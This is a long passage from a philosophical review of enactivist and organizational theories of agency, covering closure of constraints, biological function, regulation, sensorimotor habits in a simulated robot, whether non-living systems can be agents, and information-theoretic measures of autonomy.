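To show that agents are a distinctive kind of cause, he compares forces with triggers. A whisper carries about a billionth of a joule, yet it may send millions of people to another country. Pushing the same bodies there would take between a billion and a million billion joules. But this contrast does not single out agents, because a small trigger can have a large effect wherever there is stored energy to release. Pressing a button takes very little energy and can launch a rocket, which stores a great deal.

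Barandiaran's comparison with a sieve is more useful. The size of a sieve's holes determines which grains of flour pass through, so predicting the result doesn't require following each grain. Somewhat similarly, the pattern of rotating cells in a heated layer of liquid constrains how its molecules move, but unlike the sieve, the pattern is made of what it constrains. Barandiaran argues that an organism's organization amplifies some of the many small fluctuations in and around it, and channels them into behaviour that helps sustain that organization. In his view, the agent causes its action through this selection, without any extra force or immaterial will.

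He finds support in the philosopher Denis Walsh, who says that the means in a goal-directed system depend on the goal, whereas in a mechanism the effect depends on the cause. If the goal stays the same and the starting point changes, the means change too. A bacterium that starts on the other side of the sugar makes different turns but still tends to end up near it.

A thermostat also behaves like this, running the heater for longer when the room starts at 10 degrees than when it starts at 18. Barandiaran therefore has to add that the bacterium's goal, unlike the thermostat's, comes from its own organization. That is the connection between asymmetry and norms that he and his colleagues were looking for in 2009, but it makes asymmetry less useful as a separate test. Osmosis and the kitten were supposed to fail on asymmetry alone, even when the interaction served a norm of the cell or the kitten.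 Excluding them still requires establishing what caused the change without appealing to whose need it met.

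## Closure of constraints and biological function, from 2009

Varela's definition of organizational closure requires processes to depend on one another and to make up a unit, but it does not specify what kind of dependence is enough. The water cycle seems to qualify, since the sea supplies vapour for clouds, the clouds supply rain, and the rain feeds rivers that refill the sea. A candle flame also depends on its own effects. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, find the same gap in the theory of autopoiesis. The theory describes a cell as open to matter and energy but closed in its organization, without explaining how the two fit together or which components form the closed network.

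Their answer is that closure holds among the things that channel a cell's processes, and not among the processes themselves.

### From cannon barrels to enzymes

The chemist Peter Atkins described work as a constrained release of energy. In a cannon, for example, the barrel lets the hot gas from burning gunpowder expand in only one direction, so the gas pushes the ball out. In the open, the gas would spread in every direction and move very little. Stuart Kauffman then asked where the constraints come from. Making a cannon barrel takes work, and firing the cannon only wears the barrel out. But a cell uses some of the work that its constraints make possible to build more of those constraints. Its enzymes, for example, channel the energy in food into reactions that help to make new enzymes. Kauffman called this a work–constraint cycle.

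Montévil and Mossio turn this idea into a set of definitions. Take a process in which A becomes B, and let τ be the time that the process characteristically takes. Something, C, is a constraint on the process at τ if and only if:

1. C makes a difference to how A becomes B.
2. The process leaves unchanged, over τ, the features of C that make this difference.

An enzyme greatly speeds up a reaction. It changes while bound to the reacting molecule, but returns to its original state when it releases it. Over a longer period the enzyme breaks down, so it is a constraint only at the timescale of the reaction. The sugar a cell burns also affects what happens, but it is not a constraint because the reaction uses it up.

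Montévil and Mossio identify the heart's architecture (its fibres, its chambers and the tissue that conducts its electrical signals) as a constraint. It directs energy into moving blood and is practically the same after each beat as before. The heart looks like a counterexample because it seems to give its own energy to the blood, but they reply that this energy comes from fuel that each beat consumes in the heart's muscle cells.

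Constraints mostly act on processes that could also happen without them. Many reactions in a cell could happen without an enzyme, but they might take centuries. A cell falls apart much sooner than that, so in practice it depends on its constraints for nearly everything it does.

### Closure in a small cell

Because constraints wear out, something has to replace or repair them. One constraint depends on another, in Montévil and Mossio's sense, if the other constrains a process that produces some feature the first needs in order to do its work. For example, an enzyme depends on ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins. The dependence is *direct* if no later process has to finish the job. A set of constraints is closed if:

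1. Each member depends directly on at least one other member.
2. At least one other member depends on it, directly or indirectly.
3. The set does not split into two separate closed sets.

An imaginary cell has a membrane, an enzyme that makes fats for the membrane, and a transporter protein that lets in amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The cell also has ribosomes, but these three constraints are enough to show the pattern.

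| Constraint | What it does | What it depends on directly | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Holds the ingredients of new proteins close together | The enzyme, which makes its fats | The enzyme and the transporter |
| Enzyme | Speeds up the reaction that adds new fats to the membrane | The membrane, since ribosomes could not build the enzyme if its ingredients drifted apart | The membrane |
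| Transporter | Lets amino acids in | The membrane, which holds it in its working shape | The enzyme, indirectly, since ribosomes build it from amino acids |

If all of a cell's transporters stop working, amino acids no longer arrive, and the cell cannot replace its enzymes as they decay. The membrane then loses lipids that are not replaced, and eventually it leaks. Precariousness can be described in this way, by tracing how the failure of one constraint leads to the failure of others.

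The loop also spans different timescales. The membrane has to stay intact for the minute or so it takes to build an enzyme, although each reaction that renews the membrane lasts a tiny fraction of a second. The enzyme acts in a tiny fraction of a second but takes much longer to build. Montévil and Mossio argue that every closed system needs both slow processes that support faster ones and fast processes that support slower ones.

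If the cell lives in a crack in a rock, it may depend on the crack for shelter, but the crack does not depend on the cell. The cell's acid may also etch a pit in the rock that the cell has no use for. Neither belongs to the closed set. The membrane and the enzyme form a closed pair without the transporter, but Montévil and Mossio would not call the pair a separate system, because they attribute closure only to the largest closed set that biologists have been able to describe.

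The water cycle lacks closure because the constraints on it, such as the shape of the ground, lie outside it. Rain becomes part of the river but does not channel it. A flame also appears to lack closure, because it has a single overall pattern and no second constraint for that pattern to depend on. Writers in this school have not always used "closure" so strictly. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, counted the flame as closed and gave other reasons for denying that its parts have functions.

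Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, think it highly unlikely that closure occurs outside biology. But some rivers build natural levees by dropping silt along their edges when they flood. The levees keep the ordinary flow in its channel, the flow scours the channel, and the channel carries the silt that maintains the levees, so the levees and the channel each seem to constrain a process that maintains the other. A defender could answer that they are really one structure, or that the dependence is not direct. A defender could also reasonably say that a levee, unlike a cell's parts, can last a very long time without upkeep. But the definition of closure does not say how quickly a constraint must decay, so this second answer adds a requirement. Montévil and Mossio do not claim that closure is sufficient for life.

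Organisms that depend on each other raise a different difficulty. Hernández and Vecchi (2019), in *The Interactive Construction of Biological Individuality Through Biotic Entrenchment*, point out that mammals must eat other organisms to get the amino acids they cannot make. Some species depend on a partner so closely that neither can live alone, so it is unclear whether each partner is closed or only the pair. Montévil and Mossio can exclude looser arrangements, such as a group of people in which some hunt and others cook, because hunting maintains the cooks only through further processes. They admit that closure would be much less useful if it could not pick out individual organisms within closer partnerships.

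### Functions without ancestors

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but we ordinarily count only the pumping as its function. According to selected-effects theories, this is because natural selection favoured past hearts for pumping, not for their noise. According to dispositional theories, a part's function is what it currently contributes to some capacity of the system it belongs to. Mossio and colleagues object that selected-effects theories make a part's function independent of what the part does now. They also think dispositional theories are too broad, since many effects contribute to some capacity or other.

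On their own account, a trait has a function in a system if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. It contributes to maintaining the system's organization.
2. That organization produces and maintains it.
3. The system is differentiated, which means that it produces several distinct structures that contribute in different ways.

The heart helps maintain the body by circulating blood, the body builds and maintains the heart, and other organs contribute in different ways. Oxygen also helps maintain the body, but the body does not make it, so oxygen is useful without having a function. A flame is not differentiated, so its parts have no functions. Under the 2015 definition of closure, the account is simply that every constraint subject to closure has a function.

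The same loop is the source of the norm that the heart is supposed to pump, because otherwise the body, and therefore the heart, would cease to exist. We can see this without knowing anything about the heart's ancestors. If chemists assembled a bacterium from scratch, its transporters would have a function as soon as its parts were maintaining one another, though a strict selected-effects theorist would have to say that they had none.

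An organ can have a function without being vital. People can live without sight, but a sighted person's way of living depends on it, so the eyes have a function. Mossio and colleagues call each such way of staying alive a regime of self-maintenance. They also allow that the nose has a secondary function of holding up glasses, because this contributes to a more complex regime that also maintains the nose.

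Malfunction is harder to explain, because a part that malfunctions must still have the function it fails to perform, but a heart that has stopped pumping no longer helps maintain the body. Mossio and colleagues therefore assign functions to types of trait in classes of similarly organized systems. A particular heart malfunctions if it does not do what hearts do to maintain bodies of that kind.

This account doesn't appeal to natural selection, but it makes some norms less intrinsic than others. A failing heart threatens a person's life, so that person's survival supplies a standard for the heart. If a blind man has reorganized his life so that nothing in it depends on sight, his eyes count as defective only by comparison with sighted people's. Mossio and colleagues concede that the relevant regimes depend on context, but deny that the choice between them is arbitrary.

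### Short histories and long ones

Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue, in effect, that the organizational account is another historical theory. A new enzyme molecule cannot have helped to build itself. Earlier molecules of the same enzyme did that by keeping the cell going, so if the new molecule's function is meant to explain why it exists, the explanation has to refer to what its predecessors did. The account would then share the fault it finds in selected-effects theories, that we can learn nothing about what a part does now from its function.

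Mossio and Saborido, whom Cuciniello quotes, reply that there is no order in time between constraints that depend on each other. A description of closure covers a period long enough for every constraint to act and treats it as a single block. This captures the pattern, but each molecule still has a history. A defender does better to accept the history and point out that it can be very short. It need only cover the time this particular cell has been running, not its ancestors. The dependence also holds in the present, since the membrane would deteriorate if the enzyme stopped working now.

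Ovaries and testes do not fit this answer, because an animal can live without them. Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive organs have no function with respect to the individual animal, but suggest that these organs function within a larger self-maintaining system that includes successive generations. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) develop this suggestion in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*. According to Cuciniello, they were responding to Delancey, who had proposed separate theories for functions within a generation and across generations.

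Appealing to the larger system preserves a single theory of function, but that system's history is the history of a lineage, which is much closer to what selected-effects theorists talk about. Artiga and Martínez say that this makes the account historical. It also creates a problem for the theory of agency. An organ can have a function for something larger than the body it is in, but this tradition holds that an agent needs a norm of its own. Many Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die soon afterwards, so the journey works against the fish's own survival. If the norm that the journey serves belongs to the lineage, the fish is not acting on its own behalf, even though its behavior looks highly purposeful.

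### Regulation

A closed network can recover from small disturbances simply because its parts depend on one another. Bich, Mossio, Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, in a 2016 paper that Cuciniello summarizes, distinguish this kind of recovery from regulation, which requires a special kind of constraint.

The bacterium *E. coli* can digest lactose, but making the enzymes for this is wasteful when no lactose is around. A repressor protein binds to the bacterium's DNA and blocks the genes for those enzymes. When lactose enters the cell, a sugar made from it attaches to the repressor. The repressor then comes off the DNA, and the cell can start making the enzymes.

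The enzymes channel the breakdown of lactose, while the repressor channels the production of the enzymes. The repressor is a second-order constraint because it acts on other constraints. The cell's ordinary metabolism makes the repressor, but whether the repressor blocks the genes at a given moment depends on lactose, not on how fast the cell makes repressors. Bich and his co-authors call such a constraint decoupled. Without some decoupling, a control mechanism would vary with the activity it is supposed to control.

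The concept of regulation describes something close to Di Paolo's adaptivity in organizational terms, since it specifies what sort of part responds to a change in conditions and switches the system to another way of maintaining itself. Japyassú, Neco and Nunes-Neto (2021), in *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups*, apply a similar test to insect colonies. They conclude that a single ant trail, which persists because each ant that follows it adds scent, is too simple to make the colony an individual with a personality. In some species, however, rival groups of recruits also stimulate and inhibit one another during a collective decision, and they think these colonies come closer to qualifying.

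Moreno and Mossio's book *Biological Autonomy* (2015) brings together closure, function and regulation, and extends regulation to how organisms behave in their surroundings. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) criticize the book for treating agency as a "primitive gift of life". This seems unfair, because closure and regulation are conditions a system could fail to meet. But López-Díaz and Gershenson are right to ask which experiments would show that a system meets them. Turning off the repressor is a good example because it shows what the repressor controls and what the cell loses without it.

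### Who controls the parts?

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) hold that specific parts of an organism are always in control, and that it "is not a well-formed causal statement" to attribute the control of a process to "the whole system".

Cuciniello answers that the organizational account does not need the whole to do anything beyond what its parts do. Saying that an enzyme depends on the whole cell means that it depends on the membrane, the ribosomes and so on, which in turn depend on the enzyme. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, make the bolder claim that parts arranged in a certain way have causal powers that we cannot reduce to those of the separate parts. For example, fat molecules enclose a space when arranged in a closed sheet but not when scattered in water. Someone could accept this and still say that the sheet's power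 is just what those molecules do when so arranged. The theory of function does not depend on settling that dispute.

The lactose example partly supports DiFrisco and Gawne, because a particular protein controls the genes. The organizational account can still explain why this control is the *cell's*: the cell makes the repressor and depends on what it does, whereas a house does not make its thermostat. This gives "the cell switched to lactose" a definite meaning without implying that the cell as a whole pushed the protein off the DNA. However, this relation between the cell and its repressor may not be enough for agency. Potter and Mitchell, whom Cuciniello also discusses, argue that mutual dependence among parts does not by itself give an organism "executive control".

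### Two versions of purpose

Cuciniello finds two versions of the organizational account in the literature, and thinks that each succeeds where the other has difficulty. The minimal version explains how a stable organization maintains itself, and includes regulation only as a means of keeping things as they are. For example, when someone loses a kidney, the remaining one grows and does more of the work. Cuciniello argues that this version explains purpose as a natural phenomenon. Teufel objects that a whole with new parts is no longer the same whole, and she replies that the relations between constraints persist while the molecules change. But the only purpose this version explains is self-maintenance, so she regards it as a theory of physiology.

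The regulative version also covers changes in the organization itself. Leonardo Bich and Derek Skillings describe development as a regulated process that changes which functions an organism has, or how many. On their view, a tadpole's purpose is to maintain its present organization, so it is not an unfinished frog. Regulation then changes that organization, and the purpose changes with it.

Cuciniello asks how an animal that dismantles its own gills and tail can be maintaining *itself*. Rama objects that a tadpole's present needs do not explain why it becomes a frog. Nuño de la Rosa argues that just after a fertilized egg first divides, its cells do not yet form an integrated organism that could maintain itself. Bich and Skillings accept this and say that development begins only when the cells have come together as one organism.

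Defenders of the regulative version also have to explain where a regulator's standard comes from. Because a regulator is decoupled from the processes that produce it, those processes do not determine how it ought to behave. Corti has asked what prescribes the normal range of activity for such a subsystem. Organizational writers sometimes answer that regulators evolved. Cuciniello argues that regulators would then be setting goals on behalf of natural selection, and that it would be unclear in what sense those goals are intrinsic. She tentatively suggests looking at the lineage, since organisms help to shape their own evolution.

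The worry is more serious for the tadpole than for the bacterium. If a repressor fails and a bacterium makes lactose-digesting enzymes where there is no lactose, the cell wastes materials it could use now. Natural selection explains why repressors usually work, but the cell's own needs are enough to make this a failure. The tadpole's own needs do not settle whether its regulators have failed, because a tadpole that never turned into a frog might live perfectly well. Calling this a failure would require an appeal to other frogs or to the lineage, and so to some of the history that the organizational account was meant to do without.

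## Sensorimotor autonomy and habits, from 2014

A woman leaves her desk and stands in the rain to smoke a cigarette. Smoking is a mistake by the standard the organizational account applies to lungs. But unlike a Parkinson's tremor, smoking is something she means to do. She went outside for it, and she would be annoyed if someone stopped her.

A theory that derives all its norms from metabolism has trouble accounting for a woman who smokes. Its defenders could argue that the brain's reward system evolved because it usually led animals to things they needed, and that nicotine exploits it. This may explain why she smokes, but it appeals to her ancestors and makes her action look like a malfunction. The explanation works even less well for someone who skips lunch to finish a crossword, because nothing seems to have gone wrong.

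In *Sensorimotor Life*, Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran (2017) propose a second source of norms. The chapter *Sensorimotor agency* argues that an organism's biological well-being cannot be the only basis of agency, because interests beyond survival guide much of what animals with rich sensorimotor lives do.

### Habits that support one another

A sensorimotor scheme is an organized pattern of sensing and moving, such as reaching for a cup or lighting a cigarette. Some schemes become habits, which fade without use. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* explains that enactivists call habits self-sustaining because a habit prompts its own exercise, which makes it more durable. When several ways of doing something would work equally well, people prefer the habitual one.

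Habits can also sustain one another. Suppose the woman's morning coffee makes her want a cigarette, the cigarette takes her outside to the colleagues who smoke, and talking to them is why she has her coffee at that hour. If the colleagues moved to another office, all three habits might weaken. Di Paolo and his co-authors propose that a network of precarious schemes that stabilize one another can meet the three conditions of agency (individuality, asymmetry and normativity). Such a network has sensorimotor autonomy. According to Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2024), Barandiaran objects that people who equate autonomy with material self-production ignore other levels of autonomy like this one.

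The norm at this level is to keep the network going. Ramírez-Vizcaya describes sensorimotor agents as regulating their interactions with the environment to preserve their habitual ways of life. By that norm, smoking a cigarette succeeds even though it harms the body. On this account, the smoker is therefore subject to both bodily and sensorimotor norms, which can conflict.

Compulsions are an awkward case. Someone who washes her hands fifty times a day has a habit that sustains itself very well, but she may feel that it is less her own than anything else she does. Enactivists can reply that the norm belongs to the whole network of habits, and that the washing damages this network by crowding out the rest of her life. They can say something similar about a smoker who quits because smoking interferes with running.

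Someone who gives up a settled life to enter a monastery is a harder case for the sensorimotor account. Hardly any of her old habits will survive, so by the norm of the old network her decision is close to suicide, yet it looks like a clear exercise of agency. The smoker poses much the same problem for the metabolic account.

### A simulated robot with habits

*Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) uses a simulation to show that habits can sustain themselves. It compares a habit to a path across a field. Grass grows poorly where people walk, and more people choose to walk where there is less grass.

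A robot's sensorimotor state consists of the current values of all its sensors and motors, each scaled from 0 to 1. With one sensor and one motor, the state is a point in a square, and the point moves as the robot acts. The robot's controller creates nodes along the point's path. Each node stores a position (the state in which it was created), a velocity (how the state was changing at that moment) and a weight, which starts at zero. The controller follows three rules.

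1. It adds a node when the existing nodes near the current state are too few or too weak. The new node has no effect for 10 units of time, so that what the robot has just done does not drown out what it did earlier.
2. The weight *w* of each node changes at the rate dw/dt = −1 + 10d. Here *d* measures how close the current state is to the node. It equals 1 when they coincide and drops quickly towards 0 as they separate.
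3. The motors change according to an average over all the nodes, in which near and heavy nodes count most. Each node contributes the motor change it recorded, plus a pull towards its own position.

The second rule makes habits precarious. The equations imply that a node gains weight only while the state is within about 0.05 of it, and that it maintains its weight only if *d* averages at least 0.1. A new node that the robot never revisits keeps about 15 per cent of its original influence after 1,000 units of time. As old nodes weaken, the first rule lets the controller add new ones, which record what the robot is doing at that time.

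Egbert and Barandiaran began with a robot that had one motor and one light sensor and moved along a line past a light. They drove it back and forth on one side of the light for 20 units of time. When they handed control to the nodes, the robot continued with nearly the same rhythm and at nearly the same distance. When they later put it back at its starting place, it soon returned to the pattern. It could not have learned to change its rhythm after ten seconds, because nothing in its sensorimotor state tracks time.

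The next robot had two wheels and two directional light sensors. For 100 units of time, a fixed program made it drive straight to a light, wiggle towards it, or turn away from it. Every 50 units, during training and afterwards, the researchers moved the robot to a random place. After training, the robot continued to approach or avoid the light as it had learned. The behaviour lasted longer than the training nodes would have without reinforcement, so the robot was sustaining the behaviour by repeating it.

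The last experiment involved no training. The researchers scattered 5,000 nodes along random walks through the space of sensorimotor states, started the robot from many random positions, and sorted its eventual paths by eye. They found five kinds, including a circuit around the light shaped like a square with rounded corners. All five kept this robot near the light, but robots with other random nodes had habits that kept them away from it, or habits of both kinds. Some habits did not last, as when one robot turned in a tight loop that drifted towards the light until it reached states where other nodes began to control its movement.

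The programmers wrote the rule that repetition strengthens a pattern, so the model cannot show that habits must work that way. But the rounded square came from the nodes, the robot's body and the light together, without the programmers choosing it. The robot's body and motors never wear out, so only the habits are precarious.

Egbert and Barandiaran argue that a habit includes its performance as well as its nodes. If something stops the robot from performing the habit, the nodes fade and the habit disappears. They compare this to the rotating cells in a heated liquid, which vanish when the heating stops. The comparison is a good one, but those cells are not considered agents. The researchers leave open whether a single habit could be enough for agency, or whether it requires a self-regulating network of habits.

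### Do such habits meet the conditions of agency?

Egbert (2018), in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, applies the three conditions to the same kind of model. He argues that certain structures in the simulation are autonomous individuals that can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that benefit their own viability. He then compares this adaptation with bacterial swimming, both the kind that depends on metabolism and the kind that does not.

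Only the first kind of swimming responds to the cell's own condition, and the rules of the 2014 model make such a response difficult. A hungry animal tends to look harder for food, but when the robot neglects a habit, the habit's nodes weaken and have less effect on the motors wherever stronger nodes are nearby, which makes further neglect more likely. The pull towards familiar states can restore a habit after a disturbance, but no new process starts when the habit is in danger. A smoker who goes without cigarettes does crave them more for a time, which is closer to hunger, but that craving comes from nicotine's effects on her body.

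Many neuroscientists would also object that agency is weakest in habits. They contrast habits, which a stimulus triggers, with actions that depend on how much the animal currently values the outcome. In the standard example, a rat short of salt takes its familiar route to water even though another route leads to saltier water. Egbert and Barandiaran answer that newer experiments suggest the systems behind these two kinds of behaviour are more closely integrated than researchers had thought, and that their robot's current behaviour depends on a long history and not on a fixed trigger. That makes habits richer than reflexes, but it doesn't show that the rat's route is a goal of its own. Saying that the rat's habits are doing well is also a less convincing defence of the rat than the same remark is of the smoker.

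### Tomczyk on agents that are not alive

If habits are enough for agency, engineers need not build machines that make their own parts, which has proved very difficult. Egbert and Barandiaran quote Di Paolo's suggestion that robots could have "the mechanisms for acquiring a way of life" without having life. The robot's controller would have to change with use, whereas a language model's parameters stay fixed when it runs. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, which presents a later controller of this type, treats a habit as the behavioural counterpart of the autopoietic cell. *Transforming Agency* (2024), a study of language models, also accepts that sensorimotor life can ground agency, and describes people as "a mesh of habits".

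The smoker's habits set a norm that conflicts with her survival, so a norm can depart from the needs of a living body. But she is alive, as is everyone else whose habits psychologists have studied, so her case does not show whether habits are enough to set a norm without a living body.

Tomczyk starts from two notions of agency. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that an agent must have beliefs and intentions, and therefore language, which restricts agency to humans. The three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues mention neither language nor life, so she asks whether something that is not alive could meet them.

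Her first candidate is a person and a device working so closely that they continually affect each other, as when someone uses a smartphone to solve a problem. She argues that the pair forms a single system that sets its own boundaries, starts its own activity and pursues something it values. Her other candidate is a group, such as a queue, whose members have to follow a norm that the queue itself produces and no single member could impose. She also discusses the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that a social system consists of communications that give rise to other communications, rather than of people. From such cases she concludes that autonomous agency does not require biological life. She does not want to rule out that someone will one day create an artificial agent, which she expects would function like an organism without being biologically alive.

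Both candidates have weaknesses. The smartphone user would get by without the phone, so it looks like a tool rather than a part of her. Tomczyk reports that the management theorist John Mingers objects that a group does not produce its members, who can leave when they like and belong to several groups at once. Mingers also objects that Luhmann never adequately explains how communications arise from the people who make them.

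Even if both candidates are agents, they do not support Tomczyk's conclusion about machines. She grants that these systems meet the conditions because of their living components. The cases therefore support the claim that an agent need not itself be alive, but not the claim that an agent could have no living parts. Her essay sets aside wholly artificial systems as a separate question, and its closing remarks about them raise a possibility that its argument does not establish.

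### Could a habit have something to lose?

Other enactivists put more weight on the living body. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) say that any adequate account of how a body can be a cognitive system has to recognize that the body is self-individuating. *Could all life be sentient* (2025) makes the broader claim that the concepts needed to explain life, including agency and value, are also the ones needed to explain mind. These claims do not settle the matter, since defenders of habits, including Di Paolo as a co-author of *Sensorimotor Life*, apply the same concepts at a second level.

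The stronger claim is that habits have stakes only in a body that can die. If someone deleted all the nodes in the 2014 model, the robot would be undamaged and would start to form new habits. The loss does not seem bad for the robot, so anyone who thinks its habits have stakes has to say that the loss is bad for the network of habits, which no longer exists. But a path across a field also disappears when people stop using it, and we don't think this is bad for the path.

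The defender can reply that the path, like the flame, does nothing to regulate itself, and that a richer network of habits might. A bacterium's atoms also survive its death undamaged, and according to the autopoietic tradition, its organization, rather than its atoms, has something to lose. A critic who accepts this must explain why an organization of chemical reactions can have something to lose but an organization of activities cannot.

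One reason is that the bacterium's organization makes its own parts. The smoker's habits alter her brain, but her metabolism builds and maintains it, and the robot's habits do not produce its wheels. So the network of habits produces much less of what it needs than the bacterium does. Another possible reason, though a weaker one, is that only a living thing can feel a loss. *Could all life be sentient* distinguishes responding to a stimulus from feeling, so a critic who requires feeling cannot simply assume that the bacterium feels.

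The two sides therefore agree that something is at stake for a system only if its existence depends on what it does. They disagree about whether a pattern of activity can be such a system when something else makes and maintains the body that performs it. Harvey (2024) observes that AI has overwhelmingly meant building tools for people to use, which have no agency or motivations of their own. Both sides can accept this, since hardly anyone has tried to build a machine whose habits matter to it.

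The defenders of habits seem to have the stronger argument in principle. Once the tradition allows that an organization can have stakes without feeling anything, it has no obvious reason to limit stakes to chemical organizations. But the defenders' conclusion applies to a network of habits that detects when it is breaking down and acts to prevent it. The 2014 robot has no such network, and the people who have one are also living organisms.

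## Is autonomy all-or-nothing or a matter of degree?

A path across a field maintains itself in a limited way, because it attracts the walkers who keep it clear. A bacterium maintains itself far more thoroughly. Theorists of organizational autonomy disagree about whether such cases differ in kind or only in degree. The answer affects the claim that something is at stake for a system only if its existence depends on its own activity. If that dependence comes in degrees, stakes presumably do too, and a machine that did a little to maintain itself would have a little at stake.

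### Why closure seems to have no halves

When the transporters of the small imaginary cell stop working, its enzyme and then its membrane fail too, so the cell cannot survive with only two of its three constraints working. On this view, a network either closes or does not, so a system is either autopoietic or not. Hernández and Vecchi note that closure is central to the tradition partly because it promises a clear-cut way to tell an organism from its surroundings.

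The view also makes a bacterium and a horse equally autopoietic. Moreno and colleagues point out that, for Maturana and Varela, evolution changes the structure of living things but not their organization. They think a theory of autonomy should also explain how living things become *more* autonomous.

Adaptivity, the capacity to detect and reverse a drift towards the limits of viability, can more easily be a matter of degree. A cell that can switch to five other sugars when its usual food runs out has more ways to save itself than a cell that can switch to only one.

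### Levels above a threshold

Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno (2004), in *Basic Autonomy as a Fundamental Step in the Synthesis of Life*, try to explain self-production from the bottom up. They start from "basic autonomy", which Barandiaran describes as the organization of a system that is open to matter and energy and maintains itself by generating constraints on its own flows. Flames and self-sustaining reactions fall below this level.

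In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, Moreno (2018) notes that "the simplest agent" can mean either the simplest agent known or the simplest that could exist, whether in a laboratory or at the origin of life. He argues that even people who want to build the second kind need to study how living things came to be agents.

It is harder to say what makes one agent more autonomous than another. The philosopher Margaret Boden proposes that autonomy grows as behaviour depends more on inner mechanisms that the individual has generated and can modify. Moreno and colleagues object that many single-celled organisms are better at modifying themselves than large animals are, at least in repairing themselves and changing shape. They suggest instead that autonomy grows with the variety of things a system can do to maintain itself, and with the layers of regulation that control them. In a vertebrate, for example,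 the brain regulates metabolism throughout the body. Without such a centre, a change has to spread from neighbour to neighbour, which is slow in a large body.

In *The theory of increasing autonomy in evolution*, Rosslenbroich (2009) proposes that major evolutionary innovations are steps towards independence from the environment. But large animals depend on their surroundings in ways that simpler organisms do not. Hernández and Vecchi mention that humans cannot make several of the vitamins they need, and that some birds have to swallow stones to digest their food. A horse therefore ranks high on the range of things it can control but low on how much of itself it makes from simple ingredients, which suggests that there is no single scale of autonomy.

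Autonomy can come in degrees and still have a threshold. Closure could determine whether a system is autonomous at all, and regulation could determine how autonomous it is.

### Five borderline cases

A hurricane draws heat from warm sea water, and the rising air pulls in more moist air, which feeds the storm. A large hurricane survives disturbances that would break up a small one, so measuring autonomy by resilience would make the large one more autonomous. Moreno and colleagues would call neither hurricane autonomous because a storm, like a candle flame, only reacts and never selects among possible actions. They credit Howard Pattee with a related point about a tree that springs back after the wind bends it. The laws of motion fully account for the tree's movement, and nothing in the tree channels the process one way when it could have gone another.

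A virus outside a cell is a largely inert genome in a protein coat. Inside a cell, the host's machinery makes nearly everything the virus needs, so the virus is not closed at either stage. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless counts it as an unusual sort of individual, because it replicates, adapts and keeps a distinct identity. This seems right for evolution but doesn't make the virus an agent, because only the line of copies persists by being active, as with the self-copying programs in the computer "soup".

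Protocells are the hardest case for a strict threshold, because life presumably began with something like them. In an example with invented numbers, a protocell's membrane has 10,000 molecules and loses 1 per cent of them every minute. Its own chemistry replaces 60 of the 100 lost, and the pond supplies the other 40. If the chemistry stopped, the membrane would shrink to 4,000 molecules, at which point it would lose only 40 a minute. If it needs 5,000 to hold its contents, the protocell depends on its own activity. But if the pond supplied 99 a minute, the membrane would settle at 9,900 without any chemistry and would still hold its contents.

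A quantity that varies smoothly can therefore produce a sharp line, here at a supply of 50 a minute. This supports the threshold view but also creates a difficulty for it. Moving the protocell to a richer pond would take it across the line without changing anything inside it, so the pond partly determines whether the protocell's existence depends on its own activity.

Krakauer and colleagues treat individuality as continuous and nested, so an ant and its colony can both be individuals, each to some degree. Moreno and colleagues accept that a colony copes with more than its members could alone, but think its autonomy remains fairly simple. They add that in animal societies the individual has a much more complex identity than the group.

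A human body contains about 30 trillion human cells and 37 trillion microbes, according to figures cited by Krakauer and colleagues. Where host and microbes cannot live without each other, it is again unclear whether each is closed or only the pair is. The origin of cells with nuclei, in which one cell came to live inside another, is a useful precedent. Moreno and colleagues describe this as a loss of autonomy by the incorporated cell, whose exchanges with a neighbour became part of how a larger system makes itself. The loss was presumably gradual, and there may have been a long period when the question of whether there was one cell or two had no good answer. Someone who accepts the threshold can allow for such periods and still distinguish one cell from two.

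### Putting a number on autonomy

Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: An Information Theoretic Perspective*, proposed a measure based on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Let S be a system's present state, S′ its next state, and E the present state of its environment. H(S′ | E) is the uncertainty about S′ that remains once we know E. Looking back one step, the measure is:

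A = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E)

It gives the amount by which knowing the system's own state improves a prediction that already takes the environment into account. Bertschinger and colleagues say that this works well when the system cannot influence its environment. When the system fully controls its environment, they recommend ignoring the environment:

A* = H(S′) − H(S′ | S)

Suppose a box displays 0 or 1, starting with a random value. Outside it there is either a coin that someone tosses at every step or a lamp that is on or off.

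| What the box does | A (bits) | A* (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its number | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps its number nine times in ten, otherwise switches | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Copies the coin | 0 | 0 |
| Switches whenever the coin lands heads | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps its number, and the lamp copies the box | 0 | 1 |
| Copies a lamp that never changes | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, for example, knowing the present number reduces the uncertainty about the next from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a difference of 0.53 bits.

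The last two rows have the same scores, although the box controls the lamp in one and the lamp controls the box in the other, because an observer would see the two always match in both cases. Flipping the lamp by hand would show which controls the other, and Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of their measure for cases where the structure of the interaction is known. The fourth row remains a problem even with that version, because the box and the coin jointly determine the result. Bertschinger and colleagues concede that nobody can attribute the cause to either alone.

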